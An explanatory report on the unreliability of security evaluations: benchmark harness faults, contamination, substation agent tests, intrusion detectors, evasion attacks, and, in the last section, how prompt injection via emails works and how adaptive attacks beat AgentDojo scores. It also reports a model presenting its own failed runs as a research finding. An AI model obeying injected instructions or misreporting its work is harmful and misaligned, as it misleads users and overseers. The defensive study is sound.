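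Berriche and colleagues write the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as five steps, one inside another:

$$S_b(m)=A_b\big(E_b\big(I_b(m,P_b(D_b))\big)\big)$$

The innermost step, $D_b$, is the dataset of questions and correct answers. The prompt step $P_b$ wraps each question in instructions, such as "reply with one letter". The inference step $I_b$ runs the model with settings that limit the length of its reply and determine when it must stop. The extraction step $E_b$ finds the answer within the reply and grades it. The aggregation step $A_b$ combines the grades into one number.

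The model appears only once in this formula. Changing any of the five steps can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The auditors rebuilt each of the eight benchmarks twice, once from its documentation and once from its published code, and recorded where the two disagreed. They ran two commercial models, four general models with public weights, and four models specialised for cybersecurity. Where possible, they changed one setting at a time. They examined nine settings in each benchmark and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone.

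They found 15 recurring faults, which they call failure modes.

| Step | What went wrong | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Nearly all the questions were of one kind | Over 95% of a benchmark |
| Dataset | The answer key was wrong | 238 confirmed errors among 998 suspect questions |
| Prompt | Models misread a placeholder in the answer template | 90.9 points behind similar models |
| Prompt | General instructions conflicted with the question | One answer given to 33% of questions that needed several |
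| Prompt | The template did not suit a particular model | 48 points behind similar models |
| Inference | A stop rule cut off the reply | 85.9 points |
| Inference | The length limit was too short | 81 points |
| Inference | The paper and the code used different settings for generating text | 40 points |
| Extraction | Two rules for finding the answer disagreed | 79.7 points |
| Extraction | Unreadable answers dropped out of the count | 99.8 points |
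| Extraction | A low score was good on one test and bad on a similar one | 5 places in the ranking |
| Extraction | The style of prompt changed the result | 40 points |
| Aggregation | Some scores came from written answers, others from the probability the model gave each option | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | Similar tasks used strict and lenient marking | 70 points |
| Aggregation | Percentages with different denominators appeared side by side | 90.5 points |

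The stop rule in RedSage-Bench's software ends a reply at the first new line. Qwen3.6 writes out some reasoning before it answers, so the rule cut off its reply before it reached an answer. The auditors removed the rule, allowed longer replies and stripped out the reasoning before looking for an answer. Together, these three changes raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

SecEval shows more clearly how much a single setting can change a score. It limited replies to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the service that hosted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed and returned an error message. The marking software searched the error messages for the letters A to D, found a few, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

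An inflated score is less likely to be noticed than an implausibly low one, such as 0.3% for a leading model. On a CTI-Bench task on identifying the type of weakness behind a software flaw, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and because the benchmark ignored unreadable answers, it reported a score of 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. When the auditors fixed the format problems, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

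The table lists worst cases, and some of the typical effects are much smaller. The median gap between rules for finding the answer was 1.3 points, and the median gap between the two ways of scoring a multiple-choice question was 2.8 points. Gaps of that size can still reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

The problem also affects benchmarks outside security. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI ran a science test on a model and measured 55%, while the model's developer had reported 65% on the same test. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish them.

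### Do the rankings survive?

Berriche and colleagues tested whether the order of the models could still be right even if the percentages were wrong, as it was when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. They built a common harness, software that runs every benchmark with the same settings wherever the task allows. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

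The auditors compared the old and new rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.03 for SecEval and −0.47 for MMLU-CS, a set of 100 questions on computer security. On the other six benchmarks it ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. All four security-specialised models fell on MMLU-CS, by three to seven places. This is relevant to buyers whose supplier charges more for a specialised model and cites a leaderboard to justify the price.

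Luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain the moves. The auditors redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. They did not measure how much a model's scores vary when it answers the same questions again.

The harness also has debatable settings. It uses a language model to find and mark the answers, and the auditors chose how to treat partial credit and unreadable replies. A second language model agreed with 99.6% of the marks, which suggests the marking was reliable but doesn't settle what deserves a mark. The new ranking therefore isn't necessarily correct, but the audit shows that the old one depended heavily on choices that most buyers never see.

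### Knowledge questions and security work

Even a perfectly run test measures only the skills its questions require. For their audit, Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of 2,155 questions as testing knowledge or analysis. In four benchmarks (RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, MMLU-CS and SecBench), which supply almost two-thirds of all the questions in the audit, over 95% were classified as knowledge. In a fifth, AthenaBench, over 95% were classified as analysis. But they also describe 3,000 of AthenaBench's 8,100 questions as a knowledge test, so the distinction between the two kinds may be unclear.

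An analyst needs both, and also has to operate computers. None of the 23 tasks has a model do that, so a high score leaves most of the job untested. The "skills" task in RedSage-Bench, for example, consists of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and a model could answer all of them correctly and still fail to isolate an infected laptop. Knowledge is presumably necessary for the job, so a very low score suggests the model can't do it, provided the software worked properly.

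The answer keys contain mistakes as well. The auditors found 1,140 questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker compared 998 of these with authoritative sources and confirmed that the key was wrong on 238, or 23.8% of those checked. On another 653, the key was right and the models were wrong. The 238 errors amount to about 0.5% of all the questions in the audit, but nobody knows how many more there are, because this method would miss any error that most of the models share.

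### When the model has seen the questions

Training-data contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the text a model learned from. It violates the condition that the test be independent of the system. Contamination isn't one of the 15 failure modes, so a benchmark could have none of the faults in the table and still be contaminated.

Suppose a model has already seen a share $c$ of the questions. It answers a proportion $q$ of those correctly, and a proportion $p$ of new ones. Its score is

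$$S=(1-c)\,p+c\,q$$

which is higher than its true ability $p$ by $c(q-p)$. If a model gets 60% of new questions right and 95% of familiar ones, and 30% of the test has leaked, it will score 70.5%. A stronger model that gets 80% of new questions right will score 84.5% on the same leaked test. The weaker model gains more, and a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. If 60% of the questions had leaked to the weaker model and none to the stronger one, the weaker model would come out ahead, by 81% to 80%.

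Bean and colleagues point out that reusing old material makes contamination more likely, and 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some items from earlier benchmarks. Security benchmarks have an added problem because many of their questions come from public catalogues of software flaws and attack techniques. In one kind of task, a model rates a flaw's severity from its description. If the rating is already published beside the description, a model that has memorised the catalogue can answer without any analysis. Defenders mostly want help with newly discovered flaws, which have no rating yet.

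One remedy is to test the same skill on newer material. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch did this with the video game Slay the Spire. The game is almost ten years old and models know a lot about it, so the researchers also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest level and 35% at the sequel's. Prior knowledge evidently doesn't fully explain its results, but the sequel's hardest level is easier, so the two percentages can't show how much that knowledge helped. A security test built from flaws discovered after a model's training would have a similar weakness, because this year's flaws may be easier or harder than last year's.

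Designers can also keep their questions private. SecBench reports 47,910 questions and released 3,000, of which 661 are multiple-choice questions in English. Outsiders can't check the labels or settings for the 44,910 unreleased questions.

### From reading a substation's files to moving its breakers

A few benchmarks do have models act on operational technology. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested language-model agents on 81 tasks in a simulated digital substation. A substation is a part of the power grid where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers can disconnect a line. In a digital substation, the protective devices communicate over a network using the international standard IEC 61850.

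Thirty tasks involve reading the substation's configuration files, for example to count its protection functions or find undocumented equipment. Another thirty use recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, the agent connects to a live, simulated device and explores it or changes its state, for example by opening a circuit breaker. Where a task requires a change, the testing software can check the device directly instead of relying on the agent's report.

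Keppler and colleagues ran five models, first with little more than a general command line and then with specialised tools that handle the industrial protocols. The table gives the share of tasks the models completed.

| Model | Files, general tools | Live device, general tools | Files, specialised tools | Live device, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 60.1% | 94.7% | 98.1% |
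| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 97.4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 25.5% | 96.9% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 48.3% | 96.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 39.9% | 79.1% | 57.2% |

With general tools, the models knew the standard's vocabulary and could navigate its files, but they did much worse on the live device. They lost track of where they were in a sequence or tried to change read-only values. A buyer who ranked the models by their file scores would also have got the wrong order for live work. GPT-5 nano came last on files by more than 30 points, yet it beat Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 on the live device.

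Much of the models' apparent inability to act on what they know came from a lack of suitable tools. Specialised tools raised GPT-5.1's score on the live device from 60.1% to 98.1%, which closed the gap between its live-device and file scores. The other four models still scored 14 to 22 points lower on the live device than on files. A utility that sees a score from this benchmark should ask which tools produced it. There are only 21 live tasks, each worth almost five points, so small differences between models mean little.

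Newer models have since replaced all five and would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that the live tasks have the agent explore and attack the substation, so a high score is mainly a warning that the agent could help an attacker. The tasks don't test whether the agent can notice that someone has altered a protection setting and correct it without causing a blackout. The devices are also simulated in software, so they lack the quirks of real manufacturers' equipment, and opening the wrong breaker doesn't cut off anyone's electricity.

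### What better engineering can repair

Giving up on benchmarks would be hasty, because many of the faults in the audit are ordinary software bugs, and some take only a line or two of code to fix. Allowing longer replies, correcting the template and including unreadable answers in the count would eliminate several of the largest errors in the table. Berriche and colleagues have published their harness. They also ask benchmark designers to release the exact prompts, settings and marking code, to report how many answers were unreadable, and to keep the models' raw replies so anyone can re-mark them.

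Outside checks are becoming more common too. Epoch launched a programme of benchmark reviews in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart reported eight more results. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four hadn't published enough information for a verdict. The batch is small, but it suggests that buyers often can't tell a good benchmark from a bad one by reading about it.

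Repairs of this kind make a score reproducible, but they can't turn a knowledge quiz into a test of incident response. Berriche and colleagues say that a consistent benchmark may still fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure. Fixing that requires writing different tasks, which takes far more work than fixing a stop rule.

A second defence is that the benchmarks largely agree about which models are strong. The evidence comes from the same audit. Principal component analysis is a method that finds the weighted mix of scores that best captures the differences between models. Across 23 tasks, each rescaled to have the same spread, the share of variance that this first component explains is

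$$\frac{1}{23}\sum_{j=1}^{23} r_j^2=0.9525$$

where $r_j$ is the correlation between the scores on task $j$ and the component. A typical correlation is therefore about 0.98. One number for each model, something like general ability, would be enough to predict its results on most of the tasks quite well.

Berriche and colleagues read this as redundancy, since 23 tasks that all measure nearly the same thing provide little evidence about any particular security skill. The figure also fits a more favorable reading. If a hospital is choosing between a small free model and a leading commercial one, almost any of these tests, properly run, should identify the stronger model.

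The figure probably exaggerates how well the tests would agree on the models a buyer would realistically shortlist, which are usually similar in ability. The ten models range from small ones with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, and a wide range makes any common factor look large. Scores in spelling and arithmetic, for example, would correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because older children do better at both, but much less strongly within a single class.

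The tests can also disagree on particular skills. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both have models rate the severity of software flaws, but the agreement between their rankings of ten models was only 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, the two tests put about 29 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order and 16 in the opposite order. For identifying the group behind an attack, the agreement was 0.24. Different marking rules explain much of the disagreement, so better engineering might raise both figures. Until it does, a claim that one model beats another at rating flaws may be true on only one of the tests.

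### Top index scores and real work

Epoch has compared general ability with performance at work more directly. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked in the top two. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

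The previous round, in October, used 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt. Two earlier versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65% of the marks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so scoring 65% didn't mean a model could do 65% of the job.

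In that round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake familiar from SecEval. It ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on reply length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance in real work. Designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The models did best at clearly defined jobs such as coding and worst where they had to use judgement. Security analysts do both kinds of work. They search logs for known signs of intrusion, which is a clearly defined task, but they also have to judge whether to disconnect a hospital's network.

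A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, at its release, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by three on the software engineering version.

Epoch drew its few research and design tasks from its own work, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would do other organizations' work. With a broader set of tasks, an average can again hide a weakness in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it poor at software engineering. A bank that wanted a model to repair its software could be misled by the overall ranking.

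## What happens when an AI detector moves from its test data to a live network?

Organisations were using smaller machine-learning systems to flag intrusions, malicious files or odd behaviour in an industrial plant long before they used language models for security. Researchers have tested such detectors on shared datasets since the late 1990s, and the scores are often close to perfect. *From Detection to Response* (2026), for example, reports 99.84% accuracy on CICIDS2018, a standard collection of recorded network traffic. Yet *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) points out that real intrusions remain frequent and that defenders often discover them only after weeks or months.

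### How a detector learns and how researchers score it

Many network detectors work on flows. A flow is a summary of one connection between two computers, including details such as its duration and the size of its packets. Developers collect flows and label each one as benign or malicious. They train a model on some of the flows, often 70% or 80%, so that it learns which patterns go with which label, and then test it on the rest.

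Plant detectors often learn only from normal operation. A typical one predicts each sensor's next reading, compares it with the actual reading, and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

In the formulas below, $TP$ is the number of attacks that set off an alarm, $FN$ the number of attacks missed, $FP$ the number of false alarms, and $TN$ the number of harmless events that set off no alarm.

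$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{detection rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{detection rate}}$$

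F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is nearly useless when attacks are rare. If ten events in a million are attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank's network produces a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a 1% false-positive rate would flag about ten attacks and 10,000 harmless events, so its precision would be about 0.1%. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 833 hours a day, or more than a hundred analysts on eight-hour shifts.

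| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. With $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)}$$

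Because $P(I)$ is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate $P(A\mid\neg I)$. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. A better detection rate hardly helps. In the bank's case, raising it from 99% to 100% leaves precision at 0.1%.

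Researchers still overlook this. *From Detection to Response* calls its operating point, a detection rate above 95% with a false-positive rate below 5%, critical for preventing alert fatigue. On the bank's network, a 5% false-positive rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day. Software can group related alarms so that analysts wouldn't have to open 50,000 separate cases, but it would have to group them very well.

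### Where the near-perfect scores come from

In their influential paper *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) attributed machine learning's struggles with intrusion detection to the serious consequences of errors, the diversity of normal traffic, the difficulty of getting good test data, and adversaries who try to avoid detection. They also described a "semantic gap" between finding something unusual and explaining to an operator what it means. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues (2022) identified ten pitfalls in security research and found that they were still widespread and could inflate results.

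One pitfall is data leakage, which is similar to the contamination that affects language-model benchmarks. An attacker guessing passwords may generate thousands of nearly identical network flows. If developers shuffle all the flows before splitting them into training and test sets, near-copies of the same flow end up in both.

Shuffling can also let a model train on newer data than it is tested on. A malware detector might learn from files collected in June and then be tested on files from March, although in deployment it will only have past files to learn from.

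Test data with an unrealistically high share of attacks inflates a detector's precision. By Campos's counts, attacks make up about 20% of the flows in CICIDS2017, another standard dataset. At that ratio, the bank's detector, with its 99% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 96% instead of 0.1%.

Campos measured the effect of leakage on CICIDS2017. With the usual shuffled 70/30 split, the best models reached an F1 of 0.997, similar to what earlier papers had reported. Campos then trained on all the attack campaigns but one and tested on the one left out. The best F1 fell to 0.596, and that model missed more than half of the malicious flows.

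Errors in the dataset caused part of the drop. The software that turned its raw traffic into flows had cut some connections in the wrong places, and some labels were wrong. On a version that other researchers corrected in 2022, the best F1 with whole campaigns held out was 0.949. This suggests that the errors caused much of the drop, and that testing on a shuffled split had masked their effect. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected version keeps only successful attacks. Campos's test was also harsh in places, since the dataset doesn't mark campaigns and some held-out days included attack tools missing from the training data.

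Datasets can also contain shortcuts. CICIDS2018 includes cross-site scripting, an attack that defenders normally recognise from the content of a web request. Flow records omit that content, yet Campos's models detected these attacks surprisingly well. Campos suspects that they had learned an incidental feature of how the dataset's creators simulated the attack, such as its timing. A real attacker using different tools would not reproduce that feature.

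### The same detector on another network

A more direct test is to train a detector on one network and try it on another. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that one type of model scored 95.08% and 99.79% on two datasets when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but its scores dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other. Campos trained models on CICIDS2017 and tested them on CICIDS2018, then did the reverse, and found detection rates from 24% to 68%. Those two datasets contain similar attacks, made with largely the same tools, on networks with different layouts.

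*From Detection to Response* uses the word "generalization" more loosely. Its system scored 95.30% on a second dataset, but its developers had adjusted the training for that dataset. This is evidence that the design works on both datasets when developers have labelled data from each.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested four detectors for industrial networks in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. Each detector was under 8 kilobytes, small enough to run on cheap equipment beside a sensor or a pump. All four had an F1 of about 0.97 on the network they were trained on. On a second network, with a realistic share of attacks, they scored between 0.18 and 0.28, and on a third, between 0.09 and 0.13.

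Attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic on the third network, so flagging all of it as an attack would have given an F1 of about 0.136, higher than any of the four detectors scored.

Hakim and colleagues traced the failure largely to port numbers, which indicate the service a connection is meant for. Earlier researchers had shown that a detector could do well on a widely used dataset using only the destination port. To prevent this, Hakim and colleagues replaced the exact numbers with four broad categories, but the models then relied on the categories. For one model, the strongest sign of an attack was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network but only 0.42% and 0.09% on the other two.

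The class ratio changed which network looked harder. When the researchers balanced the classes, as most earlier studies had done, all four detectors scored better on the third network than on the second, but the order reversed when the classes were in realistic proportions.

The three datasets shared few features, and the third lacked some of those, which made the test harder. A detector with richer data might transfer better.

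### Attacks that the detector never saw in training

Buyers often choose machine learning because they hope it will catch new attacks, which a list of known signatures can't. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested whether three published detectors could do this, using a dataset from a small gas-pipeline control system. The dataset has 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them malicious, with 35 types of attack in seven categories.

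The researchers removed one type or category of attack from the training data, trained the detectors on the rest, and measured how much of the removed attack they caught. When fake commands that change the plant's settings were left out, the share one detector caught fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Another detector's catch rate for commands that change the state of equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at precision would not have noticed these drops.

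Some new attacks were still easy to catch. Two detectors caught nearly 100% of the attacks in one category left out of training, apparently because another category in the training data used similarly unusual commands. False pressure readings far outside the normal range were also easy to detect, while those within it were often missed. Detectors trained on a single type of attack mostly caught that type and its close relatives. Kus and colleagues concluded that the detectors behaved much like lists of known attack signatures, despite their reputation for finding anomalies.

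All three detectors had trained on labelled attacks. Detectors that learn only from normal operation don't depend on attack examples, but Kus and colleagues note that they generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

### Point adjustment can reward random guessing

Tests of detectors for industrial plants often use SWaT and WADI, recordings from a water treatment plant and a water distribution network that researchers built and then attacked. One attack in these recordings can last for hundreds of sensor readings. Many papers score detectors with point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them.

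There is a sensible reason for this. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that operators care whether an alarm went off during an event, and that the number of readings above the threshold matters little. Unfortunately, the adjustment also rewards guessing. A detector that flags each reading at random with probability $p$ hits an attack of $L$ readings at least once with probability

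$$1-(1-p)^L$$

A detector that flags each reading at random with probability $p=1\%$ has a more than 99.99% chance of flagging at least one reading in an attack of 1,000 readings. Point adjustment then counts every reading in that attack as detected. If attacks of this length make up 12% of the data, the random detector gets a detection rate of almost 100% and a precision of 93%, which gives an F1 of about 0.96, compared with about 0.02 without point adjustment.

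Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* that, with point adjustment, random guessing scored 0.963 on SWaT, while the best of seven published methods scored 0.941. On plain F1, random guessing fell to 0.218, and a simple method based on principal component analysis scored 0.833, higher than all seven.

Point adjustment is still used despite the criticism. *DARTs* (2025) uses it for every result it reports, including those on SWaT and WADI. Other researchers have moved to replacement metrics, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could score well on these. A random detector with only one attempt could not easily do so on any of them. But researchers often run a method several times and report the best result. Under one popular replacement, the best of three random attempts came within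 10% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the 250 recordings in the main benchmark. Metrics based on precision and recall were much less vulnerable to this, and Lyu recommends them. A buyer should also ask how many times a detector was run to get its reported score.

Counting whole attacks is reasonable if false alarms are reported too. *DAICS* (2020) reports that its detector caught 14 of WADI's 15 attacks, and that its false alarms would have required a person to step in 5.3 times an hour. That false-alarm rate may determine whether a control room with two people on the night shift can use the detector.

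### When normal operation changes

Drift, the change in normal behaviour over time, can affect a detector even on the network where it was trained. A detector trained on last year's normal behaviour may flag this year's as an attack.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, using five detectors on SWaT, WADI and a third industrial dataset. They set an alarm threshold that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded. On later normal data from SWaT, four of the five detectors exceeded it 78% to 80% of the time, so the alarm would have been on for most of an ordinary day. The fifth detector, which builds a model of the process from normal operation, exceeded it only 1.3% of the time.

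Constantly updating the detectors' model of normal behavior barely improved their average performance in tests by Shi and colleagues. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a randomly chosen moment during an attack than to a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The average AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with constant updates. Updating improved some detectors and worsened others, including the fifth detector on SWaT, whose AUC fell by 0.369. Updating during a long attack can lead a detector to classify the attack as normal. An attacker might exploit this, which would be a form of data poisoning.

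Updating only the detectors whose model of normal behaviour no longer fitted the data raised the average to 0.809. The researchers chose which detectors to update without looking at the attack labels, but they used the whole recording, including parts an operator would not yet have had. On short batch processes, the same rule worked for only 5 of the 17 recordings where it called for an update.

### Evasion and false sensor readings

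In all these experiments, the attackers made no attempt to evade the detector, but a real attacker may. Hakim and colleagues ran an automated evasion attack against their four detectors, using 100 examples from the network where they had trained them. Accuracy started at about 94% or 95%, then fell to roughly half for two of the detectors and to 6% for the other two. The two that fell to 6% were among the better ones at coping with a new network, so doing well on one test did not predict doing well on the other. The sample was small. The attack also altered the numbers that describe a connection, and an intruder might not be able to produce every such combination with traffic that still works.

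In a plant, an attacker can also falsify sensor readings. The water utility's operators might see a steady reservoir level while the real level falls. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026), of the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, tested 11 detectors against this kind of manipulation. Blakely took recordings of normal operation from a simulated chemical process and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, added disturbances modelled on cyberattacks, and checked what the detectors flagged.

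Blakely set the false-positive rate in advance at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. For six of the seven disturbances that Blakely could apply to both systems, the table shows the share of disturbed moments that the best detector of each kind flagged. The classical detectors use long-established statistical methods and fairly simple algorithms.

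| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drifts and drops out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop becomes unstable | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1% |
| Sensor loses precision | 100% | 79% | 100% | 0% |
| Small changes that resemble an operator's | 100% | 1% | 100% | 12% |
| Flow oscillates | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
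| Earlier readings replace live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A buyer who saw only the simulator results would have expected far too much from the neural networks. The detectors' ranking was more consistent, but about 22% of pairs reversed order between the two systems. The systems also differ in ways other than one being simulated and the other real, so simulation may not explain the whole gap.

Every detector in the comparison failed on replayed readings. These are hard to spot because they are real readings, recorded during normal operation. Better training on data from the same sensors may not help much. The utility would need a source of information that the attacker doesn't control, such as a technician who goes to look at the reservoir.

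### Do detectors help when engineers tune them on site?

Most engineers installing a detector trained on somebody else's network would fit it to their own data, set a threshold acceptable to their staff, and combine it with ordinary rules. A Stanford University lecture on Sommer and Paxson's paper recommends similar steps, including narrowing the detector's task and processing its alerts further. It also suggests using machine learning to find which features matter, then building a conventional detector from them.

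Rules can remove many of the false alarms that result from a low base rate. Suppose the bank adds a rule that ignores alarms from scheduled backups and requires a second suspicious sign, such as a login from an unfamiliar device. If the rule removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, the bank is left with about 100 false alarms and nine real ones a day. Precision rises from 0.1% to about 8%, and a small team could check the remaining alarms. The gain depends on the rule and the detector making different mistakes. If both react to the same unusual but harmless traffic, the rule will remove far fewer false alarms.

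Narrowing the task sometimes helps too. Campos trained separate models for single types of attack. On CICIDS2018, this raised the detection rate for DDoS attacks (floods of traffic from many computers) from 0.2% to 68.4%, although only half of the alarms were correct.

Training detectors on data from the second network had mixed results in Hakim and colleagues' study. One detector's F1 on that network rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after it trained on 14,805 labelled examples. Another reached 0.59 with 2,961 examples but fell back to 0.43 with more, and a third never improved. Few utilities have thousands of labelled attacks on their own equipment to train on.

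Blakely's results from the sodium facility are the closest thing here to field evidence, and they are fairly encouraging. The detectors were trained only on the plant's own records of normal operation. For seven of the nine disturbances tried, at least one classical detector flagged essentially every affected moment without using a neural network, at about three false alarms a day.

A plant would have to run several of these detectors together, because each misses some problems. One measures how quickly readings change, so a sensor stuck at a wrong value looked less abnormal than a healthy one, though detectors that compare levels caught the fault easily. Four detectors together could produce up to 12 false alarms a day. The test period also fell within the training period, so the results don't show how well the detectors would handle the kind of drift Shi and colleagues measured. The simulated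 attackers also hadn't tailored their disturbances to any particular detector.

Blakely's method is also useful to buyers because it adds disturbances to recorded data, so the test doesn't endanger the facility. The water utility could do the same with its own records, training a detector on one year and testing it on the next, before connecting anything to the control room.

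## Why do good scores against prompt injection fail against attackers who adapt?

An attacker who wants to falsify sensor readings, as in Blakely's tests, needs access to the plant's data. But an email may be enough to mislead the water utility's AI agent, because the agent reads messages from suppliers and any of them could contain a prompt injection. Developers often measure resistance to prompt injection with a fixed set of attacks, and the best models now block nearly all the attacks in several well-known sets. Yet models and defences with excellent scores have repeatedly failed when someone designed an attack specifically for them.

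### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an equipment log or a supplier's email. The model bases its response on the whole sequence, and no separate mechanism stops text in an email from acting as an instruction. Staff at CAISI call this the latest version of a very old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

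Database programmers had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into the name field of a web form. They largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs a name as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers can put markers around an email and train the model to give the developers' instructions priority. But the markers are just more tokens, and the training only gives the model a tendency, which may not hold for an email unlike any of its training examples.

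A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in data, because ordinary documents contain many legitimate ones. A supplier might write "run the pump at half speed until the new bearing arrives", and the utility would want its agent to pass that on. An attacker could send the same sentence about a healthy pump. To distinguish the two, the agent needs to know who wrote the message and whether the pump needs a new bearing, and it may not be able to tell either from the wording.

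### How AgentDojo produces a score

AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each setting, the agent has tools for actions such as reading messages or making payments. Each test case pairs a legitimate user task, such as summarising the day's messages, with an injected task that the attacker wants done, such as sending a login code to a stranger. The instructions for the injected task are placed in data that the agent reads while working on the user task. If the agent carries out the injected task, the case counts towards the attack success rate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full set has 949 cases. Testers also record how many user tasks the agent completes, because an agent could avoid attacks by refusing to read any email, but it would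 then be useless to the user.

AgentDojo is a static test when it is run with its standard attacks. CAISI experimented on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best models at resisting those attacks, yet attacks designed for this model raised the attackers' success rate from 11% to 81%. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI developed the new attacks using only office tasks, but the attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about a particular organisation.

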